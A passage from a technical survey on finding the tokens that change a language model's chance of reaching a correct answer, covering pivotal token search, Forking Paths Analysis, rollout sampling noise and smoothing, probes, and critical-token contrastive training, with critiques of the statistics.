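| 10 | 0.158 | 0.224 | 50% |

With 529 rollouts per estimate, the threshold of 0.2 is more than six standard errors, and the effects of "negative" and "(a" are clearly real. With 20 rollouts, the threshold is only 1.3 standard errors. About 113 rollouts per estimate would make it three standard errors.

An open-source version of the search, documented on Ecosyste.ms, uses the settings in the last row by default (10 samples and a threshold of 0.2). Fewer than 50% of all tokens will be false detections, since the search skips most tokens and many positions have success probabilities far from 0.5. Still, a single detection with these settings is weak evidence that a token is pivotal. Abdin and colleagues state that their algorithm finds only pivotal tokens, which is true if the success probabilities are exact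 but not if they are estimates.

Ko and colleagues criticize fixed thresholds for this reason. They look only for drops in success probability, and call a token a cliff token if the drop exceeds 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors of the difference. With their 64 rollouts per position, the required drop is between 0.18 and 0.24. They found 709 cliff tokens in seven models' responses to mathematics problems.

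New rollouts show that many of these drops are real. Ko and colleagues took incorrect responses from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, that contained a cliff token, and resampled from just before and just after the first such token. The model reached the correct answer 60% of the time from just before the token and 23% of the time from just after it.

However, the rule doesn't remove enough noise. Ko and colleagues classify 47.9% of the cliff tokens from Qwen3-8B as "deterministic", which implies that the model gave them a probability above 99%. By the 1 − p limit, such a token can lower the success probability by at most 0.01, so measured drops of 0.18 or more are almost certainly sampling errors. Some errors this large are expected when a study tests every token. At a success probability of 0.5, roughly 1 in 300 tokens with no effect would pass the rule, and a response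 can easily contain several hundred tokens.

### Changes that cancel out

The search can miss pivotal tokens even with exact probabilities, because it compares only the probabilities at the two ends of a segment. A gain and a loss inside the segment can cancel out.

The cubic solution comes close to this. A segment that starts with "negative" and ends with "(a" raises the success probability from 0.42 to 0.71. This change of 0.29 is above the threshold, so the search would split the segment and could find both tokens. If "(a" had instead lowered the probability to 0.60, the segment's change would have been 0.18, which is below the threshold. The search would not have split the segment, and would have missed a gain of 0.51 and a loss of 0.35.

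Abdin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying that the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the success probability is nearly monotone, meaning that it almost always moves in the same direction over the response.

Models that correct their own mistakes often violate this condition. Ko and colleagues describe a response from Qwen3-4B in which one token lowered the success probability from 0.69 to 0.34 and a later one lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and the probability rose to 0.80. The probability would change by only 0.11 over a segment covering all of this. Of the 358 responses in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the correct answer. Some of those cliffs were probably noise, but recoveries seem common enough that a search by splitting will miss many tokens.

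The search also misses gradual changes. In the cubic solution, the success probability rises from 0.71 after "(a" to 1 at the end, but no single token raises it by as much as 0.2.

### Why full-length preference pairs dilute the signal

Abdin and colleagues developed the search to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to training a separate reward model on human preferences and then applying reinforcement learning. It compares the model being trained, π, with a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the model from before this training:

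```
m = β [ ln( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ]
loss = −ln σ(m),   where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))
```

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. The margin m grows, and the loss falls, when y_w becomes more probable and y_l less probable relative to the reference model.

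*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin as a sum with one term for each token of both responses, since log-probabilities add up across tokens. Two 300-token responses give 600 terms. Training pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with equal weight, whether or not the token contributed to the correct answer.

Suppose the cubic solution is the preferred response in such a pair. Abdin and colleagues point out that its many improbable but unimportant tokens would add noise to the update. Worse, training would make "(a" more probable, although it lowered the chance of success. The formula in the previous section gives a gradient size of about 0.95 for "negative" and 1.24 for "(a", so the harmful token would have the larger gradient. Abdin and colleagues also argue that once two responses have diverged, comparing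 the log-probabilities of their later tokens is not very informative. *TIS-DPO* (2024) similarly objects that DPO treats all tokens equally, although a preferred response can contain bad ones.

Pivotal pairs avoid this because each option is a single token. The prompt is the question plus the response up to the pivotal position. The preferred token raises the success probability and the rejected token lowers it, as "negative" and "product" would in the cubic example. Both tokens follow the same text, so the softmax denominator cancels and m depends only on how much training has changed the difference between their logits.

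The rejected token isn't always a mistake. In one of Abdin and colleagues' examples, the preferred continuation clears the fractions in an equation by "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one by "multiplying both sides by" the denominators. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to reach the right answer with cross-multiplication. A pivotal token can show which approach suits a particular model, and a human checking the response for errors wouldn't notice such a token.

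### What training on pivotal pairs achieved

The training data contained about 250,000 pairs. More than half came from multiple-choice questions, about 77,000 from mathematics, and most of the rest from programming. In a later round of DPO, Abdin and colleagues used about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses, and GPT-4o judged which response in each pair was better. They compared the model before either round with versions trained on one or both.

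| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Judged pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
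| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal pairs raised the MATH score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the judged pairs. The judged pairs did better on ArenaHard, which isn't surprising because the model that scores ArenaHard is similar to the one that judged the pairs. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other on GPQA and ArenaHard.

These results show that training on single tokens can improve a whole response, but not that single-token pairs are better than full-length ones, because the two datasets also differ in their questions, their size and the method for deciding which option was better. A fairer test would train on correct and incorrect full-length responses to the questions used for the pivotal pairs.

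Ko and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained three small models on single-token pairs in which the rejected token was a cliff token. Accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks improved more with cliff tokens that the models had been unsure about than with deterministic ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing a probability above 99%, which fits with training having lowered the average probability of the deterministic tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that most deterministic cliffs are sampling errors, so the models had little to learn from them.

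### Reading a token's value from the model's internal state

Pivotal token search needs many rollouts for every response. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether the model's internal state already contains information about which of several possible next tokens is most likely to lead to a correct answer.

For their main dataset, they chose 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. They took one response to each problem and picked a position in it, almost always from the 5% with the highest entropy. Every token with a probability of at least 1% at that position became a candidate, for a total of 2,715. They appended each candidate to the preceding text, sampled 128 rollouts, and recorded the share that were correct. A candidate's relative value is this share minus the average share for all candidates at the same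 position.

The gap in success rate between the best and worst candidates averaged only 7.3 percentage points, and at nine out of ten positions it was no more than 14.1 points, so very few of these high-entropy positions can have contained a pivotal token at a threshold of 0.2. Part of the measured gap is noise. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50%, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all candidates at a position had the same value, and none varied as much as the real data. Some of the variation is therefore real, but the simulations don't measure how much.

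Yang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the relative values. A linear probe is a weighted sum of numbers from the model's internal state, which they read just after the model processed the candidate. Training the probes does not change the model. They tested the probes on problems they had not used for fitting.

Their main measure is pairwise AUC, which shows how well a score separates the better from the worse candidate at the same position (50% is chance, 100% is perfect). They computed it only on pairs whose measured success rates differ by at least 8 points. They compared the probes with random choice and four other baselines: the candidate's log-probability, its probability rank, a probe on its embedding (the vector that represents the token regardless of context), and the overall magnitude of the internal state.

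| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 50.9% | 48.2% | 50.9% |
| Probability rank | 52.4% | 52.5% | 50.7% |
| Token embedding | 52.2% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Best probe | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

The magnitude baseline reached 53.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. The cubic example suggests that a token's own probability at a high-entropy position barely predicts whether the token will help, and the log-probability results confirm this on a larger scale. At positions with somewhat lower entropy, log-probability did slightly better, at 54.9%.

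The probes beat every baseline, but not by enough to replace rollouts. Their true accuracy is hard to judge. Noise in the measured success rates puts some pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the score of even a perfect predictor. But the table shows the best of several hundred combinations of layer, type of internal state and probe size, so some of the advantage may be luck. The best probe for Qwen3-1.7B used four numbers from one layer. When Yang and colleagues refitted a probe on the same four numbers at the positions with lower entropy, it scored 47.6%, slightly worse than chance. A probe on two numbers from another layer scored 57.3% at those positions.

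They also used a probe to choose tokens during generation, and tested this on 100 problems they had not used to fit it. Qwen3-1.7B wrote its first 4,000 tokens normally. Over the next 4,000, the probe picked the candidate at up to 64 high-entropy positions, and the model then finished the response 128 times. Accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 50.2% for normal sampling, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%. The probe beat random choice by 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.2, so it isn't clear that the probe's predictions account for the gain.

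## Resampling at every token, and how much of the result is sampling noise

Pivotal token search saves rollouts by skipping most tokens, but it can miss changes that cancel out or build up gradually. Resampling at every token avoids both problems. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues introduced Forking Paths Analysis, which does this and tracks the share of each possible answer, not just the chance of a correct one. It uses about a million tokens to analyze one short response. A later study found that most of the variation from one token to the next is sampling noise.

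### Forking Paths Analysis

The method starts from a base path, which is a single response generated with greedy decoding. It then does the following at each position in that response:

1. Take up to 10 of the most probable tokens, and keep those with a probability of at least 5%.
2. Add each of these tokens to the text before that position, and sample 30 rollouts from there.
3. Use a second language model to extract the final answer from each rollout, and sort the answers into categories.

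The rollouts from token w give an outcome distribution for that token. Averaging over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution for the position:

```
o(t, w) = (1/S) Σ_s R_s
o(t)    = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × o(t, w)
```

Here S is the number of rollouts per token, and R_s is a list with a 1 for the answer that rollout s reached and a 0 for every other answer. In the head-of-state example, the entry of o(t) for King Charles was 0.932 before the year appeared. "2021" had a probability of exactly 5%, so it would only just qualify as an alternative. The method ignores tokens with a probability below 5%, however much they would change the answer.

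Bigelow and colleagues also describe weighting each rollout by its own probability. Sampling already produces probable continuations more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It would be correct for a list that included every possible continuation once. If two rollouts have log-probabilities of −40 and −45 nats, the first gets 148 times the weight of the second, and a few rollouts can determine the whole distribution. The formula above weights all rollouts equally.

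Plotting o(t) along the response shows where the answer became more or less certain. If the distribution stays the same over a stretch of text, the tokens in that stretch made no difference to the answer. If it jumps from one position to the next, the token in between changed the likely answer. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token. Wang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any high-entropy token.

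### Change points

To find the jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues first reduce each outcome distribution to one number, its Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the distribution at the start of the response. A Bayesian statistical model then divides this series of distances into segments and fits a straight line to each. The boundaries between segments are the change points. Because the lines can slope, the model can treat a slow drift as part of one segment. The model also estimates the probability of each number of change points. Bigelow and colleagues count a response as having a change point if the probability of at least one is above 90%.

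Reducing a distribution to a single distance loses information. Suppose two answers start at 50% each. A split of 90% and 10% is as far from this starting point as a split of 10% and 90%, so a sudden reversal from one to the other would not change the distance.

The change-point model also tends to find false change points in responses where the series changes little, because it rescales the series, which magnifies small fluctuations. To counter this, Bigelow and colleagues adjusted a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the series. The number of change points they report therefore depends partly on these choices.

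### Survival analysis and a misprinted formula

Change points show the effects of tokens in the base path. A token that greedy decoding passed over might also have led to a different answer, and Bigelow and colleagues estimate this risk with survival analysis, a technique common in medical statistics. *Survival Analysis Part I* defines the hazard as the probability that an individual under observation at a given time has the event, such as death, at that time. Survival is the probability of reaching a given time without the event.

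In text generation, the event is sampling an alternative that leads to a very different outcome. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternatives whose outcome distribution differs from the base token's by more than a threshold. The main results use a Euclidean distance of 0.6 as the threshold. With two possible answers, exceeding it means that each answer's probability shifts by more than 42 percentage points.

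To survive up to position t, the model must avoid such alternatives at every position so far, so the probabilities of avoiding them multiply. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* and *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) both give this standard formula:

```
S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))
```

Bigelow and colleagues print a different one, in both the preprint and the conference version:

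```
S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)
```

With a hazard of 0.1 at each of two positions, the standard formula gives a survival of 0.90 after the first and 0.81 after the second. The printed formula gives 0.90 and then 0.99, so survival would rise as risks accumulate. A single position with zero hazard would raise it to 1 for the rest of the response. In the published results, survival falls along the response and ends below 0.3 in all three plotted examples. It was therefore presumably calculated with the standard formula, and the printed one is a mistake.

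### Results for GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The study used seven tasks, most with 30 questions and HotpotQA with about 54. Each response cost about $2 to analyze, and the whole study cost about $500.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point | Average survival to the end |
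|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice mathematics questions | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve school-level word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
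| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In many LastLetter responses, the distribution stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 wrote the final answer itself, which makes the high figure for LastLetter less interesting. The earlier reasoning hadn't settled the answer in these responses, but a change point is expected where the model writes the letters of the answer. AQuA and MMLU responses also had many change points near the end.

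The survival figure for CoinFlip is hard to believe. Bigelow and colleagues describe most of GPT-3.5's outcome distributions in this task as constant, with the answer certain from the start. A survival of 0.20 means an 80% chance of sampling an alternative that lowers that answer's probability by at least 42 percentage points. The starting distribution already includes all these alternatives, and their effects add up along the response, so the final answer's starting probability could be at most about 1 − 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.66. With equal weights, 30 rollouts per token are probably enough to avoid an error of this size. Weighting rollouts by their probability could have made the distributions much noisier, and mistakes in extracting the answers could also explain the figure.

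They also found almost no correlation between the number of change points in a response and its survival. They conclude that the two analyses identify different forking tokens. Given the CoinFlip figure, noise in the survival estimates could partly explain the low correlation.

### Examples of forks

The clearest example from Bigelow and colleagues is a HotpotQA question that requires identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common in rollouts from the start. At position 34, GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the outcome distribution immediately collapsed to that wrong answer. Rollouts that continued from "Robin" instead of "Mia" had a completely different distribution of answers.

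Asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence at the end would not have revealed any of this. After the full response, it gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%, and it gave a similar figure when asked to state its confidence as a percentage. The wrong name was already in the text by then, so the answer followed from it.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, describe a fork at an ordinary word. The model is told that a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit and asked for the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. Llama-3.2 3B correctly worked out that the book had cost 25, which makes the new price a 3% profit. But it wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and nearly all rollouts from that token on ended in "3% loss".

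Punctuation can also be a fork. In one GSM8k problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if GPT-3.5 followed "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis, and $504 if it continued with "by". Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the larger answer probably came from multiplying by the days of the week one more time. Both answers were wrong, and the correct one, $21, had been the most likely at the start.

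*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar cases from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the model's first choice was a comma, a full stop or "The". In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of the calculation. Weakening a part of its internal state that favours frequent words made it write "invited" instead, and it then reached the correct answer. This change could also have affected later tokens, so these cases don't isolate the effect of the replaced token. The paper presents them only as illustrations.

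### Can a token's own probability explain the forks?

Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's log-probability and the probability of a change point there, which suggests that surprisal isn't enough to find forks. Many of the clearest change points were at tokens with high probability. The test is limited because greedy decoding produces few improbable tokens. A nearly certain token can't change the outcome distribution much, so a large change there must be noise or a fork that the statistical model placed slightly too early or too late.

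*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a real example of high entropy at a choice between interchangeable words, "company" and "company's". The paper's detector avoids this problem by comparing rollouts, but it uses only 10 rollouts per token, so it is very noisy.

### How rollout noise depends on sample size

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the variation between neighbouring positions is real rather than sampling noise. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes much longer traces. They collected 200 rollouts for each candidate token, except on two questions, where they collected 1,000.

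Rollouts from the same text are independent draws from one outcome distribution, so the answer counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin flips to more than two outcomes. As with a success probability, the standard error is proportional to 1/√S. If two answers are equally likely at some position, two batches of 30 rollouts from that position will differ by about 10 percentage points on average, and two batches of 200 by about 4. A plot based on 30 rollouts per position can therefore show a change at almost every token even if no token has any effect.

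To check this, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues divided the rollouts at each position into separate batches and measured the total variation distance between the batches. On logarithmic axes, an error proportional to 1/√S gives a line with a slope of −0.5. They found slopes of −0.490 for the two questions with 1,000 rollouts and, for the full dataset, −0.476 for the Llama model and −0.484 for the DeepSeek model. Their appendix instead gives −0.477 and −0.458 for the full dataset. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because even with a slope of −0.458, four times as many rollouts would reduce the error by 47%, compared with 50% in theory.

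Independent draws have to produce these slopes, so they mainly confirm that the sampling worked as intended, rather than showing something new about language models. It is more informative that the curves became smooth with hundreds of rollouts, except for sharp changes at a few forks. If most tokens had substantial effects of their own, the curves would have stayed jagged however many rollouts the researchers used. Individual tokens could still have effects of a percentage point or two, because even with 1,000 rollouts the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points when two answers are equally likely.

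### What 20 rollouts per token can show

In an informal experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, sampling only 20 rollouts after every token was enough to reveal a large jump in one trace's success rate. The experimenter chose traces that ended in correct answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In that trace, the success rate was about 30% until the model wrote that something lay "anterior and lateral to this muscle", then rose to about 80%. The model had given "anterior" a probability of only 14%.

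These figures fit together if the alternatives to "anterior" led to a correct answer about 22% of the time.

With 20 rollouts on each side, the 50-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. Even so, if the true success rate were 55% throughout, a difference this large would appear by chance at about 1 in 400 tokens. The rise is credible mainly because it lasted. If the rate is constant on each side of the change, pooling the ten positions before it and the ten after it gives 200 rollouts per side, which reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

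Twenty rollouts are too few to tell whether a token raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, because that change is smaller than the standard error. It would take about 440 rollouts at each position for a 10-point change to equal three standard errors.

The experiment also can't show how common such jumps are, because the experimenter picked the three examples by hand for being interesting, after sampling at intervals of about 100 tokens. Every chosen trace ended correctly, so success had to rise to 100% somewhere in each. In another of the examples, success rose from about 30% to between 80% and 100% when the model first mentioned "Option H", before it had done much reasoning about the problem.

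### Smoothing without blurring the forks

Combining neighbouring positions reduces noise, but combining positions on opposite sides of a fork hides the fork. The smoothing model from Bigelow, Zur and colleagues deals with this in three steps:

1. **Divide the response into segments.** An algorithm called PELT looks for the division that best fits the answer counts, assuming a constant outcome distribution within each segment. Every extra boundary incurs a penalty, so the algorithm adds one only if the fit improves enough.
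2. **Combine counts within each segment.** The estimate for a position uses the counts from all positions in its segment, with less weight on those further away.
3. **Choose the settings by cross-validation.** With 20 rollouts per position, the procedure fits the model to 16 and measures how well it predicts the other 4. It does this for five different splits and keeps the settings that predict best.

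The weights in step 2 follow a bell curve. If c(j, k) is the number of rollouts from position j that end in answer k, then

```
combined count(t, k) = Σ_j exp( −(j − t)² / (2b²) ) × c(j, k)
```

where the sum covers the positions in the same segment. The bandwidth b controls how far the smoothing reaches. With a bandwidth of 3 tokens, a position in the middle of a long segment benefits from about as much data as 10 or 11 unweighted positions. Twenty rollouts per position then have roughly the same value as 200, and the standard error for an even split falls from 0.11 to 0.03.

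Step 1 can detect large changes in the success rate but may miss small ones. Suppose the success rate is 30% at ten positions and 80% at the next ten, with 20 rollouts at each position. A boundary between the two groups improves the log-likelihood by about 53 nats, which exceeds almost any penalty for adding a boundary. For a change from 50% to 60%, the improvement is only about 2 nats, so the algorithm would probably treat all twenty positions as one segment.

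The researchers tested the steps by removing them one at a time. Without segments, smoothing kept 93% to 96% of its overall benefit because most positions are not near a fork, but it blurred the forks. In one DeepSeek example, the error (total variation distance) was 0.272 without segments and 0.009 with them. Replacing the bell curve with a flat average within each segment increased the Llama model's overall error by only 0.002.

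### How many rollouts smoothing saves

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues express the benefit of smoothing as a multiplier on the number of rollouts. A multiplier of 5 means smoothed estimates are as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from five times as many rollouts. They measured accuracy by comparing the estimates with those from 200 rollouts at every position.

| Where the researchers resampled | 5 rollouts | 30 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
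|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | 22.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, every fourth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, every sentence | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when there are few rollouts per position and the positions are close together. The multipliers are approximate. In the first row, 30 smoothed rollouts appear to be as accurate as 219 unsmoothed ones, but 100 appear to be only as accurate as 160. Adding data shouldn't reduce accuracy, so this is probably because such small errors are hard to measure against a reference that is itself estimated from 200 rollouts.

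For a typical analysis, the researchers put the gain at about 15-fold within segments, or about 4-fold if the analysis must also locate forks equally well. A 4-fold gain is useful, but it doesn't make the method practical for long traces. The number of tokens generated grows roughly with the square of a response's length, so a response ten times as long takes about 100 times as many tokens, because it has more positions to resample and each rollout is also longer.

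Bigelow and colleagues found in 2024 that 10 to 20 rollouts per token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30. That comparison was somewhat too favourable to the smaller samples, because they were subsets of the same 30 rollouts and shared their noise.

### Skipping positions

Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to resample only at every fourth or eighth token. Without smoothing, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues found that this gave better overall accuracy for the same number of generated tokens, since each sampled position could have more rollouts. With smoothing, it made little difference whether they used those tokens to sample more positions or to run more rollouts per position.

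Wider spacing between sampled positions gave much larger errors near forks. The table shows the error within 10 tokens of a fork in the Llama responses, with 30 rollouts at each sampled position.

| Distance between sampled positions | Error near forks (total variation distance) |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.067 |
| 8 tokens | 0.094 |
| 16 tokens | 0.159 |
| 32 to 64 tokens | about 0.16 |

If sampled positions are 16 tokens apart, a change between two of them could have happened at any token in between. At wider spacings, the error stops growing because the analysis has in effect already missed the fork. Wide spacing can show roughly how an answer developed but can't identify the token that caused the change.

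One compromise is to resample at widely spaced positions first, then at every token around each large change. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing positions adaptively. This approach would still miss two opposite changes that cancel out between neighbouring sampled positions, as pivotal token search can.

### Where the smoothing model fails

The smoothing model is least useful at the largest forks, which are usually the ones researchers most want to measure. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues call a position a fork if the outcome distribution changes by more than a threshold from one position to the next. Smoothing improved the estimates near forks at a threshold of 0.10, but not at 0.15. At 0.20, which 21 questions reached, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than unsmoothed ones.

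Some of the advantage at the lowest threshold may come from false forks. When two answers are equally likely, two estimates from 200 rollouts each will differ by at least 0.10 about 5% of the time by chance, but almost never by 0.20 or more. If the forks come from the 200-rollout reference, some of those at the lowest threshold are probably flat stretches of text, where smoothing works well.

The model's 90% credible intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time. A likely reason is that combining counts treats neighbouring positions as having the same outcome distribution and the segment boundaries as certain. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues recommend using the estimates but not the intervals, so the method provides no reliable measure of uncertainty for a particular token.

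The evidence also covers a narrow range of cases. Both models have 8 billion parameters, all the questions are multiple-choice, and rollouts stopped after 400 tokens for the Llama model and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model. In one DeepSeek example, the fork is the point where rollouts stop reaching any answer, which may reflect the length limit rather than a change in the model's reasoning.

Silico, an AI agent made by the company Goodfire, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. Any result this new would benefit from independent replication, and the reported numbers need checking because of the two sets of slopes. The researchers have published their code, which should make both easier.

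### Predicting the outcome distribution without rollouts

If a model's internal state contains the outcome distribution, researchers could read it from there and skip the rollouts. Zur and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2 3B on ten AQuA questions. They trained linear probes, like those Yang and colleagues used for single tokens, to predict the outcome distribution at each position from the model's internal state at that position.

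They measured the error as the KL divergence between the predicted and resampled distributions. In the best comparison they highlight, at Llama's eighth layer, the error was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. They also trained probes on the internal state of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text, and these had an error of 0.19. Most of the information therefore seems to be available from the text, but Llama's internal state provides some more.

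Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out positions from the same responses they had used for training. Neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of a training response a position came from. A stronger test would use new questions. Probes also need rollouts for their training data, so noise in the outcome distributions would affect them too.

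They also found a connection between forks and the model's internal state. In the book example, they added a vector to the internal state to steer the model towards the correct answer, "3% profit". This often worked before the model wrote "loss" and almost never afterward. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached that answer without steering. They used the same vector at every position, so a different intervention might still have changed the answer after "loss".

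## Critical tokens found by comparing the log-probabilities of two models

Measuring a token's effect with rollouts takes a lot of compute, and surprisal, which takes little, misses most of that effect. A possible compromise is to score the same token with two models and subtract one log-probability from the other. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of comparison to look for critical tokens, which are tokens in a wrong solution whose replacement makes a correct answer much more likely.

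### Tokens after which every rollout fails

Lin and colleagues first located critical tokens by resampling. They took 100 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B to GSM8K problems. For each token, they kept the text up to and including it, sampled 64 rollouts, and counted the correct ones. The critical token was the first one with no correct rollouts.

They then returned to the position just before that token, made the model write a different one, and sampled 64 continuations. On average, 31% of the continuations were correct, and 90% of the solutions had at least one correct continuation. In one example, the critical token is "owed", and the model does much better if it writes "paid".

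The 90% figure follows largely from the definition of the critical token as the first with no successful rollouts. At least one rollout from the token before it must have succeeded, and those rollouts start from the same point as the replacements. Even a success rate of 3.5% gives a 90% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The 31% is better evidence, because zero successes in 64 rollouts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, so sampling error can't explain the whole increase.

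The criterion doesn't require a sudden drop, though. If the success rate has already gradually fallen to 2%, a token with no effect has a 27% chance of getting zero successes and being labeled the critical token.

Critical tokens also differ from the errors a person would mark. The abstract of the version published in 2025 describes a "substantial divergence" between the two. This is plausible, because a model can recover from a real mistake, and a correct step can commit the model to an approach it can't finish. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same term for tokens in correct solutions, and counts a token as critical if every alternative the researchers tried led to a wrong answer.

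### A model of correct solutions and a model of wrong ones

Resampling at every token required about 580,000 extra tokens per solution on GSM8K and 7.6 million on MATH. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the answer was correct. They trained one copy of the model, the positive model, on one correct solution per problem. They trained another, the negative model, on half of the wrong solutions. Each token in a wrong solution then gets a score s:

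```
ln s = (1 + β) ln p − β ln q − ln Z
```

Here p is the token's probability under the positive model, and q is its probability under the negative model. Z makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Lin and colleagues set β to 1, which makes s proportional to p²/q. A token with a low score is probably critical.

The table works through "owed" with invented probabilities, assuming only three possible next tokens.

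| Next token | p | q | p²/q | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paid" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.930 |
| "owed" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| "gave" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.058 |

The positive model finds "owed" and "gave" equally likely, but "owed" scores five times lower because the negative model favours it.

This formula doesn't fully remove the surprise that the two models share. Where they agree on every probability, s equals p. A harmless word with a probability of 0.005 under both models would score 0.005 and look more critical than "owed".

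To check the scores against rollouts, Lin and colleagues took the lowest-scoring token in each of 100 wrong solutions per model. For DeepSeek-math-7B, 20% of rollouts were correct with this token kept and 35% with it replaced. Accuracy rose for both Llama-3 models too. The contrast therefore finds harmful tokens, but often not the ones that resampling would pick. A critical token by the first definition has no successful rollouts, and at least 20 of the 100 DeepSeek tokens must have had some for the average to be 20%. It would help to know how much accuracy rises after replacing the token with the lowest probability under a single model.

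Lin and colleagues estimate that the contrast takes 0.002% as much computation as rollouts on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. Their estimate treats processing a whole solution as equivalent to generating one token, and it omits the 64 solutions per problem that supplied the training data. If every step is counted in tokens, and solutions are about 135 tokens long (the length their rollout figure implies), the contrast takes a little under 2% as much computation as rollouts.

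### Training with the scores

Lin and colleagues used the scores in a variant of DPO called cDPO. DPO, the preference training described in the section on phi-4, gives every token of a rejected response the same weight. In cDPO, the correct solution keeps its usual weights, while each token of the wrong solution gets a weight of 1 − s:

```
reward of wrong solution = γ Σ_t (1 − s_t) ln( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )
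```

The constant γ plays the same role as β in the DPO formula. "Owed" would get a weight of 0.988, and a token with a score of 0.95 would get a weight of 0.05. Training then mainly lowers the probability of suspicious tokens and has little effect on the others.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Supervised fine-tuning trains only on correct solutions, and RPO is DPO with an extra term that keeps the correct solution probable. The DPO row shows the better of two versions that started from different models.

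| Method | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | GSM8K, DeepSeek-math-7B | MATH500, Llama-3-8B | MATH500, Llama-3-70B | MATH500, DeepSeek-math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 17.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 |
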